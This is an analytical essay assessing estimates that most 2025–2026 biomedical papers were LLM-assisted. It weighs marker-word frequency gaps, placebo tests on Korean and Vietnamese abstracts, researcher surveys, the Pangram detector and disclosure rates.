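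Lee's Korean abstracts offer some evidence on whether the words spread separately or together. In 2019 and 2022, abstracts with one of five rising words were about as likely as others to contain an older, plainer verb meaning "take a look at". By 2026, the plain verb appeared in 7.3% of abstracts with a rising word and 12.7% of the others. An LLM rewriting whole abstracts would produce this pattern, but so would authors who had fully adopted the new style, and Lee accepts that the test cannot distinguish between the two.

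The Korean word for "structural" may have spread without direct help from an LLM. It appeared in 15.1% of abstracts in 2026, compared with an expected 2.5%, one of the largest rises in the collection. But none of the five models Lee tested used it nearly that often when drafting, polishing, rewriting or translating. Authors may have used other models, or the word may have become fashionable among people. If it became fashionable, people rather than LLMs may also have caused part of the rise in other words.

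Topaz and Bahl raised a broader objection in *Lexical change is not a calibrated measure of LLM prevalence or its determinants* (*PNAS*, 2026). According to Lee's summary, they argue that a shift in vocabulary does not by itself measure how common LLM use is, and cannot support conclusions about which factors drive it. Siler replied in the same issue, so they were probably responding to the 57% estimate, but their objection also applies to the 89% estimate. To calibrate the method, researchers would need to test it on real papers whose LLM use they already knew. For example, the formula should give 30% for a collection in which 30% of the papers are LLM-assisted. Holzwarth and colleagues ran this kind of test only on simulated texts.

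Lee agrees with Topaz and Bahl and therefore treats a lower bound as the main result rather than an estimate of prevalence. A lower bound doesn't need the calibration that a prevalence estimate does, but it measures LLM use only if the baseline is sound and the surplus words come from LLMs rather than from people imitating them.

### Placebo tests

A placebo test applies the method to a year before ChatGPT, when the correct estimate of LLM use is zero. Lee ran this test on Korean abstracts with both the older frequency gap and the 2026 estimator. The full collection has 398,296 abstracts from 2,282 journals, dated from 2018 to August 2026, and over-represents the humanities, social sciences and education. Lee directed an AI agent that wrote all the analysis code and the English text of the paper. The code and word counts are public, so other researchers can repeat the calculations.

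In the first run, the phrase "conclusion and suggestions" seemed to be 33 times as common as expected in a year before ChatGPT, because some journals had begun to put headings in their abstracts. Lee removed the headings and kept only journals with enough abstracts both before and after the cut-off. The next table gives the largest false frequency gap that remained for any single style word. Ranges cover the different years tested.

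| Years used to fit the line | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead | Four years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.9 to 1.4 points | 1.4 to 3.7 | 3.1 to 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Three | 0.9 to 1.2 | 1.2 to 2.2 | 2.5 | |
| Four | 0.7 to 1.2 | 1.3 | | |
| Five | 0.9 | | | |

False signals grow as the line extends further ahead, but fitting it to more years reduces them. This supports the 2026 study's use of a five-year line rather than the two-year line behind the earlier 13.5% estimate. However, Holzwarth and colleagues project three years ahead, and Lee's data do not go back far enough to test a five-year line at that distance.

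The largest false gaps nearly always came from very common words, such as a verb found in a quarter of all abstracts. When Lee counted only words at least 1.5 times as common as expected, the largest false gap was 2.2 points. For whole sets of words, chosen using half of the journals and measured in the other half, false gaps ranged from −0.8 to 2.9 points. The real gaps were 7.8 points in 2024, 20.6 in 2025 and 33.0 in 2026, all above that range.

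Lee then rebuilt the 2026 estimator, ran it on the published monthly data for "these", and got the same 25% that Holzwarth and colleagues reported. Lee also read their released code and confirmed that it uses the correct formula for the standard error, so the squares missing from the preprint's formula are only a typo.

Lee's data allowed ten placebo tests of this estimator, each projecting one to three years ahead. Nine gave no estimate because no word had risen enough to qualify as a marker, and the tenth gave 0.6%. When Lee relaxed the rule to admit any style word that had risen at all, the ten results ranged from −1.4% to 7.1%. The estimator gave 9.3% for 2024, which Lee does not treat as a prevalence because it is too close to the placebo results. The figures of 41.9% for 2025 and 72.1% for 2026 are far above the placebo results, but the 2026 figure requires projecting four years ahead,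 which no placebo test could do.

Correcting for a 7% false signal would lower the December biomedical estimate only from 89% to 88%, and the 2024 estimate from 52% to 48%.

The choice of word set caused a larger discrepancy. Lee got 41.9% and 72.1% by choosing a frequency threshold on one half of the journals and applying it to the other. When Lee used the same abstracts to choose the threshold and make the estimate, as Holzwarth and colleagues did for 2025, the results were 48.6% and 81.1%, or 7 and 9 points higher. For 2026, the word set chosen this way had a baseline of 94%, where a one-point error in the baseline changes the estimate by 3.1 points. The set chosen on the other half of the journals had a baseline of 69.5%, where the same error changes the estimate by only 0.9 points.

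Some of the 7 and 9 points may reflect chance differences between the two halves, which held only 16,000 to 20,000 abstracts a year. The biomedical collection is much larger, so random error should inflate its maximum less. But a larger collection would not reduce any bias from a search that favours sets with very high baselines. Holzwarth and colleagues could test for this bias by splitting their journals as Lee did.

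The Korean results may not carry over to other collections. Lee also studied 47,165 Vietnamese abstracts from a repository whose mix of journals had changed greatly. In the placebo year 2022, a phrase meaning "this article" was 9.1 points above its baseline. None of the apparent LLM words exceeded that level in 2025, so Lee gave no lower bound for LLM use in the Vietnamese abstracts. PMC is much larger and may be more stable, but its mix of journals and countries also changes. Holzwarth and colleagues used all eligible papers in each year rather than only those from journals present throughout.

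### What earlier tests show about English

Researchers have run placebo tests of other methods on English text. Lee applied the single-word frequency gap to the English abstracts of the same Korean articles and found false gaps of 1.1 points one year ahead and 1.6 points two years ahead. The real gap was 3.3 points in 2023 and 23.1 in 2025. Sanger and Maurer measured how far civil engineering abstracts departed from trend in every year from 2005 to 2025. They describe the shifts after 2023 as unprecedented in their collection, both in size and in how many occurred at once. The mixture model of Liang and colleagues also passed a test on papers from 2022, including a sample with no LLM text.

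These results make it very unlikely that the rise in marker words is an accident of English vocabulary. They don't test the step that turns the rise into 89%, because none of them came from applying the 2026 formula to large sets of words in full papers. Holzwarth and colleagues report no placebo test of their own. Their monthly estimates begin to increase in early 2023, when the first LLM-assisted papers would have appeared. This is mildly reassuring, but it is only weak evidence about the baseline three years later.

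The researchers already have the data for a placebo test, including about 408,000 papers from before 2017. They could fit a line to 2015 through 2019, extend it to 2022 and apply the same marker words. This would match the five base years and three-year projection behind the 2025 estimate. A result near zero would remove much of the doubt about the straight-line projection and about growing paper length. The test could not rule out changes in human writing that began after 2022, or show whether a result of 89% corresponds to LLM use in 89% of papers.

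### LLM-assisted papers without marker words

Light editing can remove a marker word as well as add one. Lee asked four models to polish Korean abstracts from 2019 and checked them for 47 rare marker words before and after. Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of the abstracts without a marker word gained one, and up to 36% of those with one lost it. When Lee presented the abstracts as rough drafts and asked three models to rewrite them, 25% to 43% of those without a marker word gained one.

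The effect must be smaller for English papers of 5,000 words, because an LLM has many more chances to add a marker and the list includes common words such as "these". But a paper still counts as free of LLM signs if an LLM deletes its only marker. Even a small group of missed LLM-assisted papers could offset a large error in the baseline. If human papers without a marker were 25% less common than projected, the December estimate should be 85%. If a tenth of the assisted papers also lacked markers as often as human papers do, the true prevalence would be about 95%, higher than the published 89%.

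Authors can also remove markers themselves, and Kobak and colleagues suspected that native English speakers do this. In a 2025 follow-up study, Geng and Trotta found that "delve" became less common after people began to discuss it as a sign of ChatGPT, while less famous marker words kept rising. People who write without an LLM may also avoid such words because of the stigma of seeming to use one, a risk that Yakura and colleagues mention. The human baseline would then be lower than the straight line predicts, and the estimate would again be too low.

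However, avoiding the best-known marker words does little to hide a full paper from this method. An author who deletes "delves" and "crucial" probably leaves "potential" or "within", and a single remaining marker is enough. Replacing a marker with a synonym may not help either, because *Exploring the Structure of AI-Induced Language Change in Scientific English* found that whole groups of synonyms have often risen together in PubMed abstracts. Holzwarth and colleagues say it is unclear whether imitation or avoidance has the stronger effect. For December 2025, the true share can be at most 11 percentage points above the estimate but could be further below it.

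### Marker words that go out of date

The 379 marker words date from 2024, and newer models tend to use different ones. Lee measured this in English with two lists. The first has 33 words widely known as signs of LLM use, such as "delve", "underscore" and "pivotal". The second has 47 words that were unusually common in 2026, such as "foundational", "merely" and "frameworks". For each list, Lee counted the abstracts that contained at least one of its words, in the Korean journals and among abstracts that three models wrote from a title.

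| English abstracts | With a word from the older list | With a word from the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 10% | 9% |
| Published in 2024 | 33% | 29% |
| Published in 2025 | 40% | 49% |
| Published in 2026 | 30% | 64% |
| Written by EXAONE 3.5 (LG, released in December 2024) | 100% | 95% |
| Written by Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic, 2026) | 40% | 78% |
| Written by GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI, 2026) | 26% | 76% |

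Published abstracts with a word from the older list became less common in 2026, while those with a word from the newer list continued to increase. Someone who relied on the older list would conclude that LLM use was falling. Every abstract the 2024 model wrote contained a word from the older list, but only about a quarter of those GPT-5.6 Luna wrote did. If every author had used GPT-5.6 Luna in this way, the 2026 formula would give about 18% with the older list instead of the true 100%.

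Lee found the same turnover in Korean. Words meaning "contribute", "emphasize" and "explore" fell back in 2026, while words meaning "suggest" and "elucidate" kept rising. The 2024 models in Lee's tests tended to use the first group and the 2026 models the second, even when the models came from different companies. This fits a change between model generations, but Lee tested only five models. Lee also warns that words chosen because they rose unusually far in 2024 would tend to fall back somewhat anyway.

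The turnover probably had little effect on the 89%, because Holzwarth and colleagues used a much longer list that includes many ordinary words. Two of those words, "these" and "findings", also showed the largest gaps in Lee's English abstracts from 2024 to 2026. The December 2025 papers also predate the 2026 models. For papers from 2026 onwards, the same list would miss more and more LLM use. Lee therefore recommends publishing complete tables of word frequencies so that researchers can choose new markers as the models change.

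## Surveys, detectors and disclosures for the same years

Researchers have also estimated LLM use without relying on marker words or a projected human baseline, by asking scientists how they use LLMs, running AI detectors on published papers, and counting the papers that declare LLM use. These methods measure different things, and their results for 2025 range from less than 1% to over 70%.

### What researchers report

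The survey closest in time to the 89% estimate is ExplanAItions, which the publisher Wiley conducted among researchers in July and August 2025. Holzwarth and colleagues report that over 70% of respondents used LLMs for writing assistance, including copyediting and translation. 王 gives the figure as 71%. Because of publication delays, the survey and the December 2025 papers cover roughly the same period of writing.

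The respondents worked in academia, healthcare and other sectors, not only in biomedicine. Wiley's press release, *AI Adoption Jumps to 84 Among Researchers*, gives a total of 2,430 respondents, but Holzwarth and colleagues list only between 341 and 557 for this question, so sampling error alone is 4 or 5 points in either direction. According to the release's title, 84% of the researchers used AI for some purpose. If Wiley asked only those people about writing, 71% of them would be about 60% of all respondents.

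Holzwarth and colleagues also collected nine earlier surveys and kept only the questions about uses likely to change a manuscript's text. The table shows most of them, with Wiley's 2025 survey in the last row.

| Period | Respondents | Use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to July 2023 | 3,838 postdocs | Refining text | 20% |
| July to August 2023 | 2,165 PubMed authors | Writing or editing manuscripts | 22% |
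| Up to September 2023 | 1,659 recent authors | Help with writing manuscripts | 21% |
| November 2023 to April 2024 | 816 researchers | Fixing grammar or rephrasing; drafting paragraphs from ideas | 50%; 21% |
| March to April 2024 | 1,043 researchers (Wiley) | Translation; proofreading and editing | 40%; 38% |
| March to May 2024 | 5,229 researchers (*Nature*) | Editing their paper; writing the first draft | 28%; 8% |
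| April to June 2024 | 226 medical researchers | Writing; revision and editing | 8%; 8% |
| July to August 2025 | 341 to 557 people (Wiley) | Writing assistance | 71% |

The 2023 surveys gave similar figures, but the 2024 figures for editing range from 8% to 50%. Differences in wording make it hard to measure growth, even between Wiley's two surveys. In the 2024 one, 40% of respondents used LLMs for translation and 38% for proofreading and editing. Depending on how many did both, between 40% and 78% did at least one. The 71% in 2025 could therefore reflect a large increase or none.

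Holzwarth and colleagues say their estimates are consistent with the surveys, but the survey figures vary so widely that this is a weak test. Their estimate of 52% for full papers from 2024 is higher than any survey figure from that year, and their 2026 estimate of 89% is higher than Wiley's 71%. They point out that people may underreport their LLM use, and that survey questions cover specific uses and can miss others. Both arguments are reasonable, but survey figures can also be too high, because people interested in AI may be more likely to answer questions about it.

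Biomedical researchers may also use LLMs less than average. *AIはバイオ研究者の生き方をどう変えるか*, an article on the Japanese site BioMedサーカス.com, describes a publisher's survey of about 5,000 researchers in which life scientists were the most cautious about AI. Ithaka S+R (2024), a research organisation that studies higher education, surveyed 770 people in biomedical research in February and March 2024. About six in ten had used generative AI in their research, and 31% of those, or about 19% of all respondents, had used it to review or edit grammar. The true figure for biomedical authors in 2025 could therefore be above or below 71%.

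### From researchers to papers

The share of researchers who use LLMs can differ from the share of papers that are LLM-assisted. A survey may count a researcher who tried an LLM on one manuscript as a user, even if they wrote the next four without one. This raises the share of users relative to the share of papers. But a paper is LLM-assisted if even one of its authors used an LLM, which can have the opposite effect.

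Surveys about general AI use are a particularly poor guide to LLM use in papers. In *LLMs as Research Tools*, Liao, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) found that 81% of researchers had used LLMs in their work, most often to find information or edit text. Only 43% had used them for the survey's category of direct writing.

Survey questions about how often researchers use an LLM come closer to measuring the share of papers written with an LLM's help. *AI for Science 2026*, a white paper cited in the BioMedサーカス.com article, is based on answers from 10,480 researchers in March 2026. When polishing or editing papers, 44.6% used AI every time or almost every time. The share was 46.8% among those with less than three years of research experience and 36.1% among those with 20 years or more. All three figures are far below 89%, but they leave out researchers who use AI only some of the time.

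Co-authors could close much of that distance. Suppose *k* people work on a paper's text, and each has a probability *r* of using an LLM on it, regardless of what the others do. The probability that at least one of them uses an LLM is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*

For 89% of papers to involve LLM use, *r* would have to be 89% if each paper had one writer, 67% if it had two and 52% if it had three. Counting only the habitual users in the white paper would give about 69% with two writers and 83% with three.

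The assumption that co-authors decide independently whether to use an LLM is unrealistic, because they often share a laboratory, a language and working habits. If they all behaved alike, a paper with more authors would be no more likely to involve LLM use. The truth must lie between full independence and identical behaviour, so the surveys make 89% plausible, but they would fit a prevalence of 70% equally well.

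The estimate for 2023 is harder to reconcile with the surveys. By the middle of that year, 20% to 22% of researchers reported using an LLM on their text, and Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 19% of the year's papers were LLM-assisted. But many of those papers were already in peer review when ChatGPT came out, so the share of papers should be lower than the share of researchers. Some authors may have used an LLM when revising, and a paper with several authors is more likely to include at least one who used an LLM. The 19% also has a standard error of 5 points, and a true value near 10% would fit the surveys better.

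### Why an AI detector found 12%

*Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* (Richard She, 2026) examined 5,077 papers published in 2025 by 13 journals, including *Nature*, *Cell*, *eLife* and *Nature Communications*. Pangram, a neural network trained to recognise LLM text, scored overlapping passages of several hundred words. It classed at least one passage as AI-written in 12.4% of the papers. The analysis left out methods sections, but that can't explain the gap between 12.4% and 77%, since Holzwarth and colleagues estimated 68% for discussions alone in 2025.

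False positives probably contribute very little to the 12.4%. Pangram flagged none of 1,000 papers from 2021, which suggests a false-positive rate below about 0.3% of papers. No passage in them reached an AI likelihood of 50%, which Richard She describes as far below Pangram's standard threshold. The test's one gap is that it cannot measure false positives among people who have picked up an LLM-like style since 2021.

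To test how often Pangram misses AI-written text, Richard She took ten papers from 2021, removed the abstract, introduction or discussion, and had several LLMs write a replacement based on the rest of the paper. Pangram classed every section from three of the models as fully AI-generated. For GPT-5.1, which was too new for Pangram's training, Pangram classed 7 of 10 abstracts, 8 of 10 introductions and 9 of 10 discussions as fully AI-generated.

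Pangram recognises sections that an LLM wrote from scratch. Richard She did not test it on human-written paragraphs that an LLM had only polished, although polishing is more common than drafting in the surveys. In the *Nature* survey, 28% of researchers had used an LLM to edit a paper and 8% had used one to write a first draft. The 2026 estimator can detect LLM use from one added marker word, but Pangram needs a passage of several hundred words that reads mostly like LLM output.

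The results for earlier years suggest that Pangram misses most polished text. Using Pangram, Richard She found AI writing "vanishingly rare" in papers from 2022 to 2024. Yet Kobak and colleagues, without using the 2026 formula, had found frequency gaps of 7 to 10 percentage points in 2024 abstracts from similarly selective journals. Unless most of those gaps came from people writing without LLMs, Pangram must have missed most of the LLM use behind them.

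If both 2025 figures were correct and the two collections were alike, Pangram would detect a passage in about one in six LLM-assisted papers. That is plausible if most authors only polish their text and those who start from an LLM draft revise it heavily. But drafting may be common enough to cast some doubt on this explanation. According to Elsevier's web page *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work*, 38% of researchers use AI to write or draft papers and reports. Selective journals, however, may receive fewer such drafts, and authors may rewrite them more thoroughly.

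A large gap remains within individual countries, so the choice of journals matters less than it might seem. The comparison by country is approximate, because Richard She assigned papers to countries by the senior author's institution and Holzwarth and colleagues by the first author's.

| Country | Papers with a passage flagged by Pangram, 2025 | Estimated LLM-assisted papers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
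| South Korea | 32% | 85% |
| China | 26% | 82% |
| USA | 7.4% | 39% |

The countries come in the same order in both columns. This supports the country differences in the 2026 study, since Pangram does not use the marker-word baselines that make estimates for English-speaking countries so uncertain. It is weaker evidence for the levels of LLM use, which the 2026 study estimates at about three times Pangram's figures for South Korea and China and five times its figure for the United States.

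LLM use also seems to cluster in certain laboratories. Six of the 5,077 papers appeared to be entirely AI-generated. Richard She checked 18 other papers from 2025 by the same senior authors, and Pangram classified only two as fully human-written. These six laboratories were chosen for extreme cases and aren't a representative sample, but the clustering is a reason to doubt that co-authors decide independently whether to use LLMs.

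None of this evidence separates editing from generation. Pangram's categories, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated, grade how much of a paper looks like LLM text, which does not show how the authors used the LLM. Papers from 2025 contained more passages with intermediate scores. Richard She takes these to be LLM drafts that people revised, but human drafts that an LLM polished might score the same. Richard She's own manuscript discloses editorial help from AI tools, so it counts as LLM-assisted under the 2026 definition, whether or not Pangram would flag any of it.

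He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, had the same difficulty with another detector, ZeroGPT. They tested 30 abstracts from each month between January 2021 and June 2025 and compared the results with a mixture model's estimates. The two sets of results rose together, but only loosely (a correlation of 0.66). He and Bu suggest that ZeroGPT flags only text with strong signs of AI and misses the lightly edited or mixed text common in 2023 and 2024.

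Older detector studies are even less useful for judging the 89% estimate. The studies Holzwarth and colleagues list estimated LLM use at 4% to 13% around 2023, and two detectors gave 7% and 4% for the same kind of abstracts. One study reported 10% for abstracts published between December 2022 and February 2023. Few papers written with ChatGPT could have passed peer review by then, so many of those detections were probably false.

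### What authors disclose

He and Bu also counted the papers that declared AI help with writing. They searched full texts from leading journals in all fields for terms such as "ChatGPT", then used an LLM to identify the passages that described writing assistance. Of 75,172 papers published since the start of 2023, 76 (about 0.1%) disclosed such help in the methods or acknowledgments. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025.

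The search probably missed some disclosures. Many journals ask authors to put them in a separate section before the references, and a few accept them through the submission system or in a cover letter, where readers never see them. But even if the search missed nine in ten disclosures, the rate for early 2025 would still be below 5%.

Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) repeats He and Bu's conclusion that only one in 40 papers with signs of AI use discloses it. That ratio depends partly on word counts, because it compares the 0.43% disclosure rate with a mixture-model estimate of about 17%. Replacing the 17% with the 2026 study's 77% for 2025 would change the ratio to about one in 180. This comparison is rough because He and Bu did not limit their sample to biomedicine.

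Authors evidently don't normally disclose LLM use, so such a low rate isn't strong evidence against the 89%. In the surveys from mid-2023, about a fifth of researchers said they had used an LLM on their text, whereas He and Bu's disclosure rate for early 2023 was 0.01%, or about one of the roughly 8,000 papers in a quarter. Publication delays explain part of that difference, but the disclosure rate was still below half a percent two years later. Richard She also found no disclosure in any of the six papers that appeared to be fully AI-generated.

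Richard She writes that nearly all the journals in that study require disclosure only when AI use goes beyond minor copyediting, which would exempt much of the LLM use included in the 89% estimate. Authors may also be unsure of the rules or fear that reviewers will think less of their work, according to He and Bu. Those who do declare LLM use tend to understate it, according to telescoper, who edits an astrophysics journal.

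The rate is much higher in preprints. In *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, Tara Abrishami of the research group Epoch AI found that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using an LLM, nearly as many as acknowledge specialized tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Some of these LLMs may have been used for tasks other than writing. In the Ithaka S+R survey, 22% of the biomedical researchers who had used generative AI in their work had used it to write code.

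The 17% therefore does not correct He and Bu's 0.1%, which covers only help with writing in journal articles. Disclosure habits can also change within months. Abrishami reports in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* that the share rose to that level from only 4% in April 2026. Since authors have little reason to declare AI use that never happened, the 17% is a reasonable lower bound on LLM use of some kind among the preprints it covers. It is compatible with 89%, but also with much lower figures.

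Only the surveys support a high figure, and only if several authors work on each paper or many respondents understate their use. The low disclosure rates do not conflict with a high figure. Pangram detected almost no LLM use in 2024, while the 2026 estimator puts it at 52% for that year. This discrepancy most needs explaining, and it probably arises because Pangram misses text that an LLM has polished. Researchers could test this by having an LLM polish passages from 2021 and running Pangram on the results.
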